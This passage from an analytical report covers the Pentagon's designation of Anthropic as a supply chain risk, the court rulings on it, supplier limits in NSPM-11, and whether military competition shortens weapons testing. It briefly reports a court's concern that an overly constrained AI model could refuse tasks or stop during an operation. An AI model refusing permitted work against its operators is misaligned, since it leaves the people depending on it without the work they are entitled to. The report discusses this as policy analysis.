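Amodei refused the demand on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation in early March, under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

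The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly during an operation. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Both can be true, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without any action by the company. The dissenting judge wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation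 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely. Employees of Google and OpenAI had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, in their personal capacity.

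### Limits on suppliers in NSPM-11

The June 2026 memorandum that ordered the directive's update also reduces suppliers' leverage after delivery. Agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system or disable, degrade, or materially modify it, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* describes this as a ban on such changes without the government's prior approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

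For Anthropic's deployed models, the first rule would have changed little, since the company already lacked that access. It matters more for a supplier that runs a model on its own servers and could cut it off. There is a reasonable case for the rule even on safety grounds, because a commander needs to know that a system will not be shut off during an operation, and an unannounced update could invalidate earlier test results. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous flaw might have to wait for permission to fix it, or let the military keep using the system.

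### What a refusal can achieve

A supplier can decline a contract or insist on terms before it signs. It can also draw public attention, as Google's employees and Anthropic did. Some defenders of the Pentagon's position accept a supplier's right to refuse work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticised Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) but agreed that a company may "decline its business". Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

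This freedom limits what a refusal can do for safety. By September, the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, which *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) called a fast-tracked migration. Amodei's judgment was about Claude and gave no evidence on whether another company's model would be more or less reliable.

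The replacement still has to be tested by someone else. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before operational use, partly by giving it prompts that resembled real tasks and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not perform or supervise these evaluations, so its departure did not necessarily weaken them. But such tests fall well short of trials against an adaptive enemy. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to develop standard methods for testing national security AI, which might narrow this gap.

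Refusal can even make testing harder if the company that leaves knows its model's failures best and the companies that stay are less inclined to raise problems. Neither withdrawal has been shown to have this effect. A company worried about reliability could reduce this risk by giving the Pentagon's testers its list of known failures before it leaves, though the testers would still have to find the replacement model's failures themselves.

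## Whether military competition shortens testing

Testers can find a weapon's flaws only if they have enough time and staff to look for them. If rivalry between countries takes these away, Directive 3000.09 could stay in force word for word while weapons reach the field with less evidence behind them. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Sound testing takes time and staff.
2. Governments believe that it is dangerous to field a weapon later than a rival.
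3. This belief reaches test programmes through deadlines, staffing, budgets and waivers.
4. Less testing leads to more unintended engagements.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) gives the clearest version of the argument that competition shortens testing. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he denies that there is an AI arms race in the usual sense. Scholars normally reserve the term for abnormally fast growth in military spending, and AI research made up only about 0.7% of the Pentagon's 2020 budget. But he thinks belief in a race is itself dangerous, because countries that want to field AI before their competitors may cut corners on testing. He treats this separately from the danger that automation will speed up combat until people lose control of it, which could happen even with well-tested weapons.

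Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, is more pessimistic. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report, he argues that complex and opaque new technologies will produce accidents, and that pursuing military superiority makes them more likely. Deterrence doesn't help, because it discourages attacks rather than mistakes. Danzig's argument doesn't depend on anyone shortening a test, so more testing would only partly address his concern.

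Michael Horowitz puts more weight on how militaries choose to use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and notes that militaries have barely begun to make the organizational decisions that will determine its effects. In later work, he imagined the Cuban Missile Crisis with autonomous ships and examined the risk of accidents with systems that people cannot control.

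### How long testing has to take

To show that the radar hunter's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, the Army would need about 300 days of flights without a failure. Learned systems also need new test methods, and the Pentagon lacked them well before its recent push for speed. Scharre cites a 2019 assessment in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

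However, much of the delay may come from testing late rather than from testing thoroughly, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that major weapons programmes expected delivery of their first capabilities to take about 12 years on average, up from 10 years in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems that testers discover, but GAO says the tests tend to expose assumptions that were too optimistic from the start.

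GAO wants programmes to involve testers in early planning, test in repeated cycles and ask users for feedback throughout. It also wants testers to have access to digital twins, virtual copies of a weapon. Officials at nearly half the programmes it examined had not asked testers for input on their acquisition strategies. Air Force testers said getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation, which better planning could have avoided.

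The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. It rejected one, which would have required the Navy to make formal agreements on how testers get feedback from users. The Pentagon and the Navy also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays, which GAO said it had not meant to do. If they are right that testing isn't what delays programmes, they have less to gain by cutting it.

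Some evidence suggests that software teams can be both fast and careful. In August 2021, the Air Force was scheduling evacuation flights from Kabul with a planning tool from its software unit, Kessel Run, when the tool began to fail under the load. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) describes how engineers tried their changes in a digital staging area and fixed the tool within 12 hours. They could do this because they had developed the software in short cycles with its users. But a scheduling error might have forced a plane to land in the wrong country, which is far less serious than a missile hitting the wrong target.

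Early testing weakens the claim about time more than the claim about staff, because someone still has to join the early planning, check the simulator against real flights and retest each new version. Some proposals would add work at the start. For example, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, on the grounds that brittleness is a design problem that operators cannot fix later.

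### Rivalry with China and other reasons to hurry

Replicator was a clear example of a military programme hurried by competition. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers. The programme reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline, so an urgent target does not guarantee rapid fielding. In 2021, Hicks had also ordered a framework for testing AI, so she evidently thought the department could move quickly and still test its systems.

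Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy applies the same urgency to the whole department. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the strategy puts the department on a wartime footing, calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for development. Its subtitle, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, shows its competitive aim. The strategy is strong evidence of pressure, but it does not show that any programme has skipped a test.

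Impatience with bureaucracy is another motive. The June 2026 memorandum that ordered the directive's update blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum dropped its predecessor's requirements for several layers of review before deployment. The memorandum also ordered a plan for computing facilities that include an AI test range, so it does not treat all testing as a barrier.

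Cost is the main theme of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The November memo that Vincent obtained describes the command's mission as building affordable uncrewed forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means forcing the enemy to spend more than the United States. When Hegseth announced the command, he compared cheap drones to the English longbows that defeated armoured French knights at Agincourt. Ukraine's heavy use of drones also gives the Pentagon reason to want them, whatever China does. An agreement with China to test weapons more carefully would therefore remove only some of the pressure.

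Governments may also be right that delay is dangerous. In 1991, a Patriot air defense battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error had made the system lose track of incoming missiles when it ran for a long time without a restart. Ding recounts that specialists knew about the error and had already written a fix, but did not prioritize it because they doubted crews would run the computer that long. Faster delivery of the fix could have saved those soldiers.

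Whether it makes sense to delay a weapon for more testing depends on what the tests would find. Suppose a new drone defense would save two soldiers a month. A six-month delay would lead to 12 deaths, so the extra tests would have to prevent more than 12 to reduce total deaths. But officials often can't estimate how many deaths the tests would prevent until they have run at least some of them. The people at risk may also differ, since soldiers bear much of the harm from delay and civilians may bear much of the harm from errors.

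### Cuts to testing and oversight

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to lay off civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order cut the office from 94 people to about 45. The official reason was efficiency, not competition with China. In November, a second memo required the department to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements so that it could field urgently needed weapons faster. In its next budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports.

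The staff cut reduces the Pentagon's capacity for independent oversight, but it does not show that weapons now go through fewer tests. The services do the testing themselves, and the law still requires the Director to approve operational test plans for major programmes. If the office still handles as many plans, each employee has about twice as much work. The November memo is better evidence for the argument because it explicitly ties reduced oversight to speed. However, the memo does not record whether programmes dropped any tests as a result, and the budget request is only a proposal.

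GAO's October 2026 report covers a different kind of oversight. It examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services and Special Operations Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) sets out the answers:

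- Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so.
- Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles.

These gaps are worrying, but the answers do not measure how much testing each project received. GAO also warned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 by February 2026 and probably had more. Some obstacles had little to do with haste. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

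The Pentagon's AI office has a Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include testing and monitoring. By February 2026, the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The vacancies limit the division's capacity, although it was never responsible for carrying out most weapons tests. In August 2025, the department had moved the AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new arrangement helped the office move much more quickly. The change may well speed up the delivery of AI, but it does not help with the vacant oversight posts.

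A council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The gap began more than a year before the January 2026 strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused it. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the division's staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

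Commanders want weapons that work, which should limit how much competition shortens testing. Scharre accepts that militaries have strong incentives to field reliable systems. But the people who depend on a weapon in combat don't usually set its budget or schedule. Militaries also tolerate a fair amount of risk. Accidents caused almost a third of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020.

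Scharre recounts that the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off vertically, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. This is good evidence that deadlines can lead programmes to cut testing, with fatal results, but the deadline came from the budget, not from a foreign rival.

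### Accidents and their causes

The Patriot's failures in 2003 are closer than the V-22 crash to the unintended engagements that the directive is meant to prevent. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery without killing anyone. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Ding counts these three incidents as a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

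Operational tests had already revealed that the Patriot might mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in crews' training. Exercises had also shown that the system had trouble telling friend from foe. Too little testing is therefore a poor explanation for the shooting down of the Tornado, because more tests would mostly have produced more warnings about problems the Army already knew about.

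The F/A-18 shootdown is more likely to reflect a gap in testing. Patriot radars could generate false missile tracks when several of them operated close together and followed the same aircraft. Ding considers this problem relatively hard to predict. Tests with several batteries and friendly aircraft might have exposed it, but it is impossible to be sure.

The battlefield made both problems worse. In the first 30 days, Patriot crews might have been expected to counter nine missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If each sortie gave the system one chance to mistake an aircraft for a missile, and it did so once in 10,000 times, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real attacks. A system that looks very accurate on a test range can therefore be dangerous when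 real targets are rare.

Crews had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, and many were inexperienced. They also relied heavily on the system's output, an example of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and stresses the role of each service's policies. The introduction to *Patriot Wars*, a report by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent decades studying the Patriot, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

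Ding blames a development process that let soldiers try the system only after changing it had become slow and expensive. Auditors had earlier found that the Army went ahead with producing the Patriot even though tests had identified major problems. This suggests revising the argument's last premise to say that pressure to field a weapon can cause accidents even when testing is adequate, if officials ignore the results.

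Poor testing may have played a larger part in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Three weeks later, GAO published an audit criticising tests of the ship's Aegis combat system. It was based on interviews completed before the accident. Threats in the tests came from a predictable area, and crews could often guess when an attack was coming. More realistic tests might have shown how easily a crew under stress could misread the displays. But here, too, a known problem had gone unfixed. An engineer had asked years earlier for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the designers had left it out.

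None of these systems used modern machine learning, so they are a limited guide to weapons that do. They also do not show that foreign competition shortened the tests. The best support for the final premise is still the general point that testers cannot warn anyone about failures they could not observe.

Combat can reveal some of those failures, and no test range fully matches a real enemy. This is a serious argument for fielding weapons early, especially if engineers can update them quickly. But even if all 12 Patriot engagements in 2003 had gone well, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 22%, assuming the engagements were independent. Combat data can also be incomplete, because the military may never find out that a drone hit the wrong vehicle far behind enemy lines.

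### Congress's proposed rules

The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill could provide some of the missing evidence. The draft would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Liang notes that the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Without more staff or money, the new duty might lead to more paperwork than testing.

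The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Its sections on autonomy came largely from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. They would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but leave out a separate proposal to ban its use in nuclear targeting.

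The committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, and its provisions will have no legal force unless the final law includes them. Hegseth's planned command also needs authorization from Congress to become a full combatant command. The officials setting it up plan to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December, but they also wrote in their November memo that Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass legislation.
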